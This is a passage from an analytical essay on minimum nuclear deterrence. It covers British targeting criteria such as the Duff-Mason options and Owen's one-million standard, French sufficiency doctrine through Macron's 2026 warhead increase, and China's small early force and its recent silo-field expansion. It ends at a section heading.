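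The table lists its options and how many submarines officials thought each would require at sea if Britain bought Trident C4, the American missile the navy preferred.

| Option | Targets | Submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow | 2 |
| 2 | Breakdown of Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities | 1 or 2 (officials disagreed) |
| 3a | Breakdown of 10 cities, not including Moscow | 1 |
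| 3b | One warhead on each of 30 targets, none in Moscow | 1 |

The group ranked the options by how certain they were to deter, with the first the surest, but believed any of them would be adequate. Quinlan privately found the second "a little on the 'heavy' side". The first option needed about twice as many warheads as any other. Government scientists calculated that this option would take 27 or 28 missiles. Since each submarine would carry 16, Britain would have to keep two submarines at sea and own five.

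The judgement that a force could deter without threatening Moscow was inconvenient for the ministry, which was still paying for Chevaline. In June 1978 a senior Treasury official, Sir Douglas Wass, pointed out that Duff's conclusions gave reason to question the project. On his officials' advice, Callaghan postponed the ministerial discussion and approved another year's funding. Owen and Healey did not see the study for about six months.

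### One million dead

In December 1978, Owen proposed his own standard, that the ability to kill one million people anywhere in the Soviet Union would be more than adequate. He doubted that the Soviet leadership would risk even one major city "for the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone". Submarines armed with cruise missiles, which he favoured over Trident, might have met his standard.

Quinlan replied that Duff's options were about ten times more destructive and that Owen's was a strike "of relatively modest proportions". He compared it with the Soviet Union's loss of 20 million civilians in the Second World War. He also warned that allies and enemies would compare a much lower British standard with the French one and with Britain's own past. Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'* also quotes his argument that Soviet leaders might doubt that a country would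 choose "incineration rather than subjugation" merely to inflict so limited a blow.

The comparison with the war is the weakest of these points. Soviet leaders accepted those losses while fighting off an invader that meant to destroy their state, so V was enormous. They might have accepted only far smaller losses to conquer Britain, a country they could live alongside. The point about incineration is better, because it allows for the probability of retaliation to depend on the damage threatened. If that damage looks too small to be worth dying for, an attacker may doubt that the defender would retaliate. But a prime minister who expected Britain's destruction would have little reason to think killing ten million Soviet citizens more worthwhile than killing one million, and might find it harder to order.

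Owen derived his figure no more rigorously than others had derived theirs, and it was based on the assumption that the Soviet Union would attack Britain alone. In a war for the whole of Europe, removing British nuclear weapons could have been worth much more to the Soviet Union than a "limited prize".

Callaghan, Owen, Healey and the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, met just before Christmas. They wanted Britain to remain a nuclear power but found all of Duff's options "unnecessarily exacting", and thought that the ability to destroy fewer than 10 cities, not including Moscow, might be enough. They lost office the following May. Margaret Thatcher's ministers chose Trident C4 in December 1979. Mason later wrote that the ministers had not specifically addressed whether the various criteria were adequate to deter.

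### Leaders as targets

When the government announced the purchase in July 1980, it said in a paper drafted by Quinlan that Trident would threaten "key aspects of Soviet power". The phrase signalled that Britain would not aim at cities as such, and Quinlan later gave an ethical reason for this. Ainslie doubts his explanation because a large share of the warheads in the first Duff option would have landed inside Moscow. To break open bunkers, the warheads would have had to explode at ground level, which damages fewer buildings than an explosion in the air but produces much more fallout. The ministry had estimated that ground-level explosions in Leningrad would expose 55 to 60 per cent of the city to enough radiation to kill most people in that area.

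*Distinction Without a Difference*, a simulation study of the Duff-Mason plans, estimates the civilian deaths from a whole attack. It uses the Duff-Mason report, other archive files and public data to build one representative list of leadership targets and one of population targets, then models the effects of nuclear strikes on each. In the simulations, the leadership strikes killed between three and ten million civilians and the population strikes killed 13 million. The leadership strikes also left large areas uninhabitable for decades. The study reaches similar conclusions for present-day Russia and Britain's current arsenal.

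These totals depend on reconstructed target lists, and the gap between three million and 13 million is large, but even the lowest estimate is three times Owen's million. The study also found that officials regarded civilian deaths on this scale as necessary for deterrence, so the change of targets did little to reduce the amount of damage Britain considered enough.

### The minimum today

British governments no longer publish a damage target such as a number of cities. In its August 2026 guide, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, the government promises to keep only "the minimum amount of destructive power" needed for a credible deterrent. It also says the consequences of attacking Britain would "far outweigh" any benefit, which is the stronger version of Gallois's rule. The government is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use the weapons.

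Britain commits to keeping at least one submarine at sea at all times. According to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), submitted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire. More than one can sometimes be at sea. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *UK Deploys Three Royal Navy Vanguard-Class Submarines* (2026) reported that three of the four were at sea, at least one of them on a deterrent patrol, though nobody had confirmed what the others were doing.

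The number of warheads in this minimum has fallen and then risen. In the 2010 defence review, quoted by the local disarmament group Salisbury CND, the government concluded that a smaller force could meet "the minimum requirement". It cut the maximum aboard each submarine from 48 warheads to 40, and the number available for use from fewer than 160 to no more than 120. It also planned to reduce the whole stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s. In the 2021 review, the government dropped that plan and raised the stockpile ceiling to 260, 44 per cent above the earlier target, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021).

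The UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* described the 260-warhead limit as "a ceiling, not a target", and blamed growing competition and new technologies for the end of reductions. BASIC, a British research group, objected that the 2021 review's new secrecy about operational numbers would let a government change its policy without outsiders noticing. The government still publishes the ceiling, but outsiders can no longer check whether a submarine carries more than 40 warheads.

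Recent decisions have mostly renewed the existing force. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. Those bombs would stay under American control, so they add nothing to what Britain could do alone. In the Northwood Declaration of the same year, Britain and France said their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* (Jinks, 2026) quotes a minister's answer from January 2026 that the government had "no plans to expand the UK nuclear deterrent" beyond submarines. In June 2026 the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* put funding for new missile and attack submarines, a new warhead and other nuclear work at £64 billion. In November the Ministry of Defence signed an £8.7 billion maintenance contract meant to get more submarines back to sea (Cazalet,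 2026, *UK MoD signs GBP 8.7 billion nuclear submarine maintenance contract*).

Some British analysts think this is no longer enough. Jinks cites a commission at the think tank Policy Exchange that called in February 2026 for a second, lower-yield nuclear system. He also studied an earlier attempt to buy one, which the government cancelled in 1993, and found that ministers and the chiefs of staff had repeatedly judged it unaffordable. They gave the task to Trident instead, largely to save money.

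### A criterion that followed the force

Quinlan wrote that logic suggested deciding what would deter and then working out the weapons, but that in the early years British officials mostly assessed "what the existing or intended force could do" and then considered whether that was enough. Ainslie argues that the same was true later, and the purchase of Trident supports his argument. An internal navy review had picked Trident C4 in 1977, before Duff's group existed. In 1978 officials recommended the missile partly because it could attack command bunkers. By July 1981, when the United States was moving to the larger Trident D5, Mason was arguing that C4 was not accurate enough to attack bunkers, since it would need four warheads to do what one D5 warhead could. Britain bought D5, mainly to avoid operating a missile that the Americans had retired.

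The criteria did have some independent influence on policy. Britain paid for Chevaline so that it could threaten Moscow again, although it could have settled permanently for threatening five other cities. Even the lowest official options would have killed millions of people. Within those limits, though, the minimum varied widely. Between 1959 and 1978, officials and ministers treated 40, 20, 15, 10, five and four cities as possibly enough, but the Soviet Union's interest in conquering Britain cannot have changed in step with those numbers.

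Britain could therefore miss its own criterion and still deter an attack. For about six years it often could not meet its criterion for Moscow, and the Soviet Union did not attack. That is weak evidence that the lower criterion was enough, because the Soviet Union may never have wanted to attack and the United States was also protecting Britain. If better sensors and defences cut the number of British warheads likely to arrive, a future government could lower its criterion again, as the ministry did in 1976. The attacker would still base its decision on its own estimate of what it could lose.

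## How France defined a sufficient force

British officials tried to calculate what would deter the Soviet Union, while the French began with a figure of speech. At the end of his briefing from Gallois in 1956, de Gaulle said that a French force only needed to "tear an arm" off an aggressor. In 1960 he told his Defence Council that the force was a political weapon, for which technical precision was not essential. But bombers and missiles still needed targets, and over the next two decades French presidents and their staffs defined the damage required as a number of dead, a number of cities and a share of the Soviet economy.

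### Matching the loss of France

The simplest of these standards was equivalence. A war with the Soviet Union would put France's existence at stake, so French planners reasoned that the damage to the Soviet Union had to match the destruction of France. De Gaulle told his ministers in January 1963 that the force would be able "to kill as many Russians as there are French", and that the Soviet Union would then certainly not attack. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president from 1974 to 1981, described the same calculation after he left office.

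Equivalence departs from Gallois's theory because it compares the damage to the attacker with what France would lose rather than with what the attacker would gain, which can be very different. The Soviet Union would have gained little by killing everyone in France, but might have gained a great deal by taking the country over intact. In practice, equivalence probably required more damage than proportionality did, since it is hard to think of anything in France for which a Soviet government would have sacrificed nearly 50 million lives.

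De Gaulle also used other, inconsistent figures. In December 1961 he ordered a force able to cut the Soviet Union's "economic function" by about half. In 1962 he said France would soon be able to kill 20 million people. He also mentioned a goal of threatening 25 to 50 per cent of the Soviet population, which meant at least 55 million people. A year later he spoke of being able to kill 40 to 50 million by 1971.

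Early targeting guidance probably covered 20 to 40 cities, and Gallois usually wrote of about 30. That number was in line with early American and British nuclear planning. It may also have been meant to match the damage France could suffer, because experts predicted that about 30 thermonuclear weapons could destroy the country. One reconstruction of an early French plan assigns six or seven bombs to Moscow, two or three to each major city and one to each of a dozen others in the western Soviet Union. If the major cities were Leningrad, Kiev and Odessa, which de Gaulle mentioned several times, the plan needed 24 to 28 bombs. France had 36 bombers, so the size of the fleet may have shaped the plan as much as any theory of deterrence did.

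Giscard said he refused to set a target as a percentage of the Soviet population. He asked instead for the destruction of 40 per cent of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals and the disruption of the country's leadership. Officials justified the change by arguing that the Soviet Union might shelter its people or defend its cities against missiles, that some important industries lay in thinly populated areas, and that Soviet leaders might not care enough about civilian deaths. Giscard later added an ethical reason. Money and technology may have mattered as much, since France was about to put several warheads on each missile, and American calculations suggested that extra warheads were more useful against industry than against population. It is unclear how far the new guidance changed the actual war plans.

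### What the force could do

France built its strategic force in three stages. The table counts every weapon available for use, with no allowance for a Soviet first strike.

| Year | Bombers | Silo missiles | Submarines | Warheads | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1966 | 36, each with a 60-kiloton bomb | None | None | 36 | 2 megatons |
| 1974 | 36, each with a 60-kiloton bomb | 18 of 150 kilotons | 2 or 3 boats, with 32 warheads of 500 kilotons | 86 | 21 megatons |
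| 1981 | 36, each with a 60-kiloton bomb | 18 of 1 megaton | 4 or 5 boats, with 64 warheads of 1 megaton | 118 | 84 megatons |

An American analyst's estimates from 1974 give an idea of how much of this force an attack on Soviet cities would have used up.

| Cities attacked | Population | Share of Soviet population | Share of Soviet industry | One-megaton warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 main cities | 21 million | 8.8% | 25% | 31 |
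| 30 main cities in the western Soviet Union | 33 million | 13.8% | 25 to 40% | 57 |
| 50 main cities | 46 million | 19.1% | 40 to 50% | 85 |

The force of the 1960s fell far short of its stated aims. If 30 of the 36 bombers had got through, they could have damaged up to 30 cities, but their bombs were far too small to destroy the largest. Lucien Poirier, a staff officer who helped to write French doctrine, calculated that by 1970 France could kill 14 to 18 million people, with only a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Eight years earlier, de Gaulle had promised that France would "soon" be able to kill 20 million.

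By 1981 France had 82 one-megaton warheads, almost enough for the 50 main Soviet cities. Those cities had 46 million inhabitants, or 19 per cent of the Soviet population, and up to half of Soviet industry. France, with about 54 million people, could therefore claim to roughly meet the equivalence rule, as well as Giscard's economic target, but not the quarter of the Soviet population that de Gaulle had mentioned. In 1980 the prime minister, Raymond Barre, had announced that France had become able to prevent a major aggression.

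Even the claim for 1981 is generous, because the population figures count everyone who lived in the cities, and many of them would have survived. The 82 warheads also include 18 in silos, which a Soviet first strike would have aimed to destroy. With five submarines, France could keep up to three at sea, carrying 48 warheads in total. Even if every missile had worked and no defence had stopped any of them, France could have responded to a surprise attack by destroying the ten main Soviet cities but not the thirty in the west, so its second-strike force still did not meet the equivalence rule.

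For about 15 years, France fell short of its own criteria, but the Soviet Union did not attack it. As in Britain's case, this is only weak evidence that a smaller force was enough. Poirier and General Guy Méry, who headed the armed forces in the late 1970s, accepted that a small force might not deter the Soviet Union in a confrontation with France alone. Establishing whether the smaller force deterred the Soviet Union would take research into how Soviet leaders judged it at the time.

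Meeting these criteria seems unlikely to have mattered much for deterrence, though. In 1966 the 36 bombers could do only a small fraction of the damage that equivalence required, yet the Soviet Union did not attack. Either that smaller threat was enough to deter it, or something else kept the peace and France's failure to reach its threshold made no difference. A Soviet planner would have seen the possible losses grow from year to year, and would have had no reason to treat the year when they matched the population of France as special. De Gaulle seems to have agreed, since he believed that the French bomb would affect an enemy's intentions as soon as it existed, however little it could destroy.

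### Neither parity nor overkill

In the late 1970s French officials began to call the force they wanted "sufficient", a term that Richard Nixon's administration had introduced in the United States in 1969. A sufficient force could do unacceptable damage, and anything beyond that was overkill. De Gaulle had said in 1964 that a man and a country can die only once. Sufficiency also meant that France would not seek parity, which would have required matching an enemy's numbers. France could not afford parity, and did not need it because it did not plan to attack Soviet nuclear weapons. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), a Polish analysis, defines the later French term "strict sufficiency" as the minimum number of warheads needed for credible deterrence.

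A state that aims at cities or industry does not need more warheads when its enemy builds more missiles, because the number of targets stays the same. Extra enemy missiles would matter if they could destroy more of the French force, but today they hardly could. All four French missile submarines share one base, and the air force's nuclear squadrons operate mainly from three airfields, according to the armed forces ministry's brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (updated June 2026). A few accurate warheads could destroy all four sites, and extra missiles would not help an enemy find a submarine at sea. An enemy with 5,000 warheads is therefore not much more dangerous to the French force than one with 500.

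Missile defences increase the number of warheads France has to fire. Suppose 40 warheads must reach their targets to do unacceptable damage. With no defences, France needs 40 surviving warheads. If defences stop half, it needs 80, about as many as one fully loaded submarine carries. If they stop 90 per cent, it needs 400, more than its whole stockpile in January 2026. From the 1970s, French designers accounted for this by hardening their warheads and adding devices to help them get past Soviet defences.

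An enemy's ability to find submarines matters even more, because extra warheads don't protect the boat that carries them. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking the only boat at sea, the boat's warheads have a 10 per cent chance of surviving, whether it carries 80 or 100. France could make up for better missile defences by loading more warheads, at least for a time, but it would need quieter boats, more boats at sea, or another kind of weapon that could survive to make up for better detection.

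### The ceiling of 300 and the increase of 2026

The French stockpile shrank after the Cold War, from more than 540 warheads to about 290. In 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300, about half the Cold War maximum. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, traces the phrase "strict sufficiency" to a speech Sarkozy gave in 2008. The next two presidents kept the ceiling. While they did, outsiders could check the number France considered sufficient but not the reasoning behind it, because France did not publish how much damage it thought necessary or how many warheads it expected to lose.

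Under the ceiling, France responded to new threats mainly by improving its weapons. Defence minister Florence Parly explained in *Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, à l'Île Longue* (2021) that because the force was "strictly sufficient", maintaining and modernising it was crucial as threats changed.

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, Emmanuel Macron said that better weapons would no longer be enough and that he had ordered the first increase in the number of French warheads since 1992. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026) gives four reasons: the development of competitors' defences, the emergence of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries would coordinate, and the risks of proliferation. Macron added that France would stop publishing figures for its arsenal, to cut short any speculation.

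The point about defences fits the logic of sufficiency best, but the point about coordination also fits. Macron said that neither an adversary nor any "combination of adversaries" should be able to strike France without suffering damage from which they would not recover. If Russia and China acted together, France would have two sets of targets and might have to cover both with the warheads on one or two submarines. Fayet also expects France to need to hit more targets. It is harder to see why regional powers and proliferation would require more warheads, since France would have fewer cities to threaten in a smaller state. France may want to keep some weapons in reserve after using others, but Macron did not say so.

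Macron also changed how France describes the damage it would inflict. Earlier presidents had promised "unacceptable damage", and most since 2001 had said that France would aim at an enemy's "centres of power". He used neither phrase. In the translation by Ifri, the French research institute where Fayet works, he said that "no State, however vast, could recover" from a French strike. Taken literally, this is a much higher standard than Gallois's. A government might give up an attack to avoid losing five cities, even if the country could recover from losing them. Destroying a country the size of Russia or China beyond recovery could take far more warheads than deterring it. But the ministry's brochure, published three months later, still describes the damage as "unacceptable", so the new wording was probably meant to sound frightening rather than to set a new planning target.

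The increase will probably be fairly small or slow. According to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*, France stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1996, which limits any large expansion. France can still reuse material from dismantled warheads. Fayet reports that the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, spoke of producing the new warheads by about 2030. France has announced no additional submarines or aircraft to carry them, so it will either put more warheads on its existing submarine missiles or build more air-launched ones.

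### Abandoned or recalculated

Analysts disagree about whether France has given up sufficiency. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) argues that it effectively has, and that it has also given up its policy of openness about numbers. The Atlantic Council also sees a significant departure from the principle. Marc Finaud, vice-president of the French disarmament group IDN, calls the speech a retreat from the doctrine of de Gaulle and François Mitterrand, the president who began the reductions. On this view, sufficiency was a limit on the size of the arsenal, and France no longer has such a limit because it raised the old one and keeps the new one secret.

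Others think France has applied the same rule to new conditions. CSIS describes a move from a fixed ceiling to a requirement that changes with the defences France has to overcome. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026), the researcher Emmanuelle Maitre told deputies that the principle of "strict sufficiency" remained, although the phrase had gone. She explained that the president decides how much damage is enough, and technical experts then work out what force could inflict it despite the enemy's defences. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) similarly treats the speech as an update of Gaullist policy.

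The government takes this second view. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' interview *Time for Strategic Clarity*, Vautrin says that France does not base the size of its arsenal on other countries' nuclear or conventional capabilities. This can be true only of their offensive capabilities, because the first reason Macron gave for the increase was their missile defences.

The second view fits the definition better. A rule that requires enough warheads to get through defences must sometimes require more of them, and 300 was never part of the rule. It is harder to tell whether defences drove the decision. CSIS thinks that France has kept the principle, but suggests that 290 warheads might have been enough to deter potential adversaries and that France also wanted a larger number to reassure its European allies. Macron used the same speech to offer those allies a role in what he called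 "forward deterrence". Fayet also suspects that France wanted to reassure them, but notes that French officials have always denied a link between the size of the arsenal and the protection of Europe. If reassurance accounts for much of the increase, France is building more warheads than its own definition of sufficiency requires.

Outsiders can no longer check whether France's force is sufficient, because France publishes no warhead total and describes only vaguely the damage the force must be able to inflict. France could call 320 warheads sufficient, or 500, and nobody outside the government could show that it was wrong.

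### Defences, detection and artificial intelligence

In his speech, Macron said that China and Russia were building increasingly sophisticated missile defences to protect their territory, and that the United States was following the same logic with Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence. He also described the newest French submarine warhead, which entered service in 2025, as optimised to penetrate every defence. The ministry's brochure goes further, saying that the sword will always beat the shield because French missiles combine speed, manoeuvre, stealth, jamming and decoys. If that were certain, better defences would be a poor reason to build more warheads, so the decision to build more suggests that French planners are less sure.

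Macron did not treat the detection of submarines as a threat. He said that *Le Téméraire*, the submarine behind him, would soon disappear at sea "in absolute discretion". The ministry also bases France's guarantee of a second strike on at least one submarine staying hidden, and adds that others could sail at short notice. Macron announced that the first of a new class of submarines, *L'Invincible*, is due at sea in 2036, and that nuclear-capable aircraft may disperse to allied bases in a crisis. Both measures could help weapons survive, though he did not present either as an answer to better detection.

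The speech does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). At the parliamentary hearing a month later, the deputy Frank Giletti asked whether AI would strengthen deterrence or make it less stable. Maitre answered that most research had concentrated on keeping humans in control of the decision to fire, while AI was already affecting many less visible parts of nuclear operations. Olivier Zajec, a professor of strategy who testified with her, worried about misread signals and sudden escalation. Neither discussed whether AI could help an enemy find a French submarine, although the warheads France is adding would be of little use if the submarines carrying them were sunk before they could fire.

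## China's minimum force and why China left it behind

Britain and France each kept at least one submarine at sea that an enemy was unlikely to find, but China relied for decades on a smaller force without such patrols. It tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and by 1985 it may have had about 150 warheads, roughly half as many as Britain or France and less than a fiftieth of either superpower's total. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019, so its history offers evidence of how small a force a government may think is enough and what can lead it to want a larger one.

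### A small force that was not ready to fire

Chinese leaders settled on a small force before they had any nuclear weapons. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) quotes Premier Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that it "should not be large". In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, whereas Gallois assumed that this would take 50.

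In 1965 the government approved a plan to develop four types of missile in eight years, but the work took about twice as long. The table combines Zhang's account of the intended targets with missile details from Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). For the DF-4, the table gives the year its designers finalised the missile, and for the others, the date they entered service.

| Missile | Range | Date | Targets planned in 1965 | Weaknesses |
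|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-2A | 1,250 km | 1966 | Soviet Far East; US bases in South Korea and Taiwan | Had to fire within hours of fuelling; depended on fixed equipment |
| DF-3 | 2,650 km | 1971 | Soviet cities; US bases in Japan and the Philippines | Mobile, but slow to prepare and needed many support trucks |
| DF-4 | 4,750 km | 1983 | Moscow; the US bomber base on Guam | Hard to move |
| DF-5 | 12,000 km | 1981 | Continental United States | Liquid-fuelled, in a fixed silo |

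Only the DF-5 missile could reach the continental United States, and Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, count just four in the early 1990s and about twenty later in the decade. Crews kept most of the other missiles in caves and had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them before firing. China's only missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s. Its bombers were parked in the open and would probably not have reached their targets. China could not detect incoming missiles, and until the late 1980s it lacked even a nationwide network of ground stations to detect nuclear explosions.

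China also chose to keep the force unready. After the first test it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its leaders have limited the weapons to deterring and answering a nuclear attack, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020). In peacetime the military stored warheads apart from missiles, as it mostly still does, and soldiers practised fitting them at launch sites. Leaders planned to raise the alert level only in a crisis. If China was attacked, crews could fire the surviving missiles hours or days later, because the strategy did not require a rapid launch. These arrangements made an accidental or unauthorised launch unlikely but left the force more exposed to a surprise attack.

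### How much retaliation China's leaders wanted

In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), the American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued that Chinese leaders thought deterrence depended very little on a force's size, composition or speed of firing. On this view, a country gains an enormous amount of deterrence from its first few weapons and hardly any more from expanding to several hundred. Lewis took his title from Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme and wanted China to have what Wu translates as a "rudimentary means of counter strike".

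Fravel and Medeiros object that Lewis inferred this belief from the small size of the force rather than from anything the leaders had said. The objection is a good one, because a belief inferred from the force's size cannot also explain that size. Fravel and Medeiros instead studied speeches, memoirs and military textbooks, and found that Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as a way to prevent a nuclear attack and resist blackmail, not to win a war. Soon after the first test, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that a few bombs would be fine. Deng told Canada's prime minister in 1983, "If they want to destroy us, they themselves will also suffer some retaliation."

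Fravel and Medeiros call this idea "assured retaliation", meaning that a small number of weapons able to survive an attack can deter because they can do unacceptable damage. But neither Mao nor Deng said how many weapons had to survive or how much damage was unacceptable. Britain had produced several such estimates by 1962, while the Chinese missile force began serious work on nuclear doctrine only in the mid-1980s. Fravel and Medeiros blame part of the delay on the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, which left the military short of expertise. Secrecy also kept most officials from discussing the subject, and nobody was likely to question Mao's views.

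"Assured retaliation" describes what China's leaders wanted better than it describes the force they had. Fravel and Medeiros themselves call China's early force arguably "highly vulnerable", and nobody could have been sure that China would be able to retaliate with such a force.

### First-strike uncertainty

Wu, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that China relied on retaliation that was merely possible. The force deterred through first-strike uncertainty, an attacker's doubt that it has found and can destroy every weapon. The political scientist Devin Hagerty introduced the term in the 1990s to explain why India and Pakistan did not attack each other. In the inequality p × D > V, first-strike uncertainty is the first of the three probabilities that make up p, the attacker's estimate of the chance that some weapons will survive.

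Wu lists four ways for a state to make retaliation certain after a surprise attack. It can build a very large arsenal, keep a very quiet submarine at sea, launch silo missiles on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random. When he wrote, China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and its mobile missiles normally stayed in garrisons or tunnels.

China hid its missiles by camouflaging silos, digging tunnels and training crews to stop and cover their vehicles when a foreign satellite passed overhead. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had required each side to give the other the coordinates of its silos, but in Wu's view the same openness would have weakened Chinese deterrence. An attacker that did not know how many missiles China had, or where they were, could not be sure of destroying all of them, even if every weapon it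 fired worked perfectly.

Mobility could protect China's missiles only to a degree. A launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range mobile missile, had six vehicles, which made it easier to spot than a single truck. Chinese missiles could also fire only from sites that crews had surveyed in advance, so in theory an enemy could disable the force by destroying the sites. Wu notes that during the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed kill of a launcher. But he warns against assuming that China's missiles were as safe, because the United States had watched them far more closely in peacetime than Iraq's.

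It is harder to say how much doubt is enough. Wu rejects the 2006 argument by the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that the United States could disarm China, because he thinks it assumes perfect intelligence. He also thinks another American scholar, Avery Goldstein, is too optimistic in treating uncertainty itself as a deterrent, since the chance of retaliation might be too small to matter. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union. By the formula, that is true only if the damage from retaliation would be more than twenty times the gain from attacking.

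Wu concluded from the historical record that foreign governments began to believe China could retaliate once it had deliverable weapons and some ability to move and hide them. They could not tell whether the missiles worked, so they assumed they did. Chinese leaders were harder to convince because they knew how many years their crews had needed to learn to launch missiles without outside help. An attacker could therefore fear the force more than Chinese leaders trusted it. Wu thinks this gap makes both sides cautious, but it would shrink if an attacker had much better intelligence.

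### Wu's survivability model

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how uncertain Chinese retaliation would have been after a Soviet attack in 1984 and after American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Models of this kind start with a list of the defender's weapons and assign attacking warheads to each. They then use the accuracy and power of those warheads, and the hardness and mobility of the targets, to estimate how many weapons survive.

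Suppose, as a made-up example, that China has twenty missiles in silos, roughly the number of DF-5s it had in the late 1990s, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of destroying all twenty, which leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has overlooked a silo, the chance of a survivor rises to about 26 per cent. Few Western planners would rely on a force with those odds, but the attacker would still face roughly a one-in-four risk that a missile survives.

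Wu concluded that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases, and that China's standard for effective deterrence was therefore very low. In a related Belfer Center seminar, *Merits of Uncertainty*, he attributed this to a philosophy that stresses the taboo against using nuclear weapons and puts political control ahead of survival.

The inference from the model to the low standard is questionable. The model measures how much of the force would have survived, and therefore the risk an attacker ran. It doesn't show that China's leaders knew how low the odds were, or that they would have accepted those odds if they could have done better. China had little money and poor missile technology in 1984. Wu's best evidence of a deliberate choice is that China could have improved the odds fairly cheaply by keeping some missiles armed and on alert, but did not. Fravel and Medeiros add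 that China had enough nuclear material for a larger arsenal.

### Whether anyone wanted to attack

Like Britain and France, China may have avoided attack only because nobody had a strong enough reason to attack it. If an attacker would gain nothing from a strike, V is zero and almost any force appears to deter. Zhang's history supports this view for the United States. China had almost no ability to retaliate against American cities in the 1980s, but Washington was then treating it as a partner against the Soviet Union. China's four DF-5s therefore probably did little to prevent an American attack.

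The Soviet Union had a stronger motive to attack, especially in 1969, when fighting on the border led to open threats against China's nuclear facilities. Its restraint is better evidence that a weak force can deter, although it had other reasons to avoid a war with China, including the very long land border it would have had to fight along. By the 1980s Chinese leaders thought they could strike back at Soviet cities. According to Zhang, they then stopped building up the force and producing nuclear material for weapons. That suggests they had a rough idea of how many weapons were enough, even if they never wrote down a number.

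The prospect of even a few Chinese missiles worried American officials. In 1967 McNamara publicly backed a thin missile defence aimed mainly at a small Chinese force, according to Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004). China would not have a missile able to reach the continental United States for another 14 years. McNamara's position shows that Washington would rather pay for a defence than accept being deterred by China.

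### From 290 warheads to 620

China first tried to make its small force harder to destroy. In 2007 it began to deploy the DF-31 and DF-31A, truck-mounted, solid-fuelled missiles that need much less preparation than the DF-5. It also built more missile submarines and has since refitted them with the longer-range JL-3 missile. Its arsenal grew slowly, to about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

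The change in scale became visible in 2021, when researchers found the three silo fields in China's northern deserts in commercial satellite images. Jeffrey Lewis was among those who identified the field near Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos there, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, and say construction began in March 2020. China is also building 30 silos for liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains further south. The new silos are in plain view, whereas Wu noted in 2013 that nobody could find China's silos on Google Earth.

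The Pentagon believes that China also intends to launch these missiles on warning, citing the silos, China's early-warning satellites (probably five by early 2025), and exercises. In a November 2021 exercise, a commander who learned that an enemy missile would kill his unit in five minutes ordered his troops to fire on the spot instead of evacuating. The report of the exercise did not make clear whether the unit had nuclear missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China’s Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015) had already found Chinese military writers arguing for faster launch. Kristensen and colleagues think the evidence could equally mean that China wants to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without a formal policy of launching on warning.

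The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 620 now. Its December 2025 report put the total in the low 600s through 2024 and said production had slowed. Like the previous two reports, it left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) expects faster growth and quotes an American commander who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". China has outpaced some recent forecasts, but not all of them. In 1984 American military intelligence predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, a total China has still not reached.

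Chinese officials deny that anything fundamental has changed. A November 2025 white paper repeats the no-first-use pledge and says that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". In an April 2026 report under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the government said that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert and raises that level only when China is under nuclear threat. The government has never defined the minimum and has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist.

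### Three explanations for the expansion

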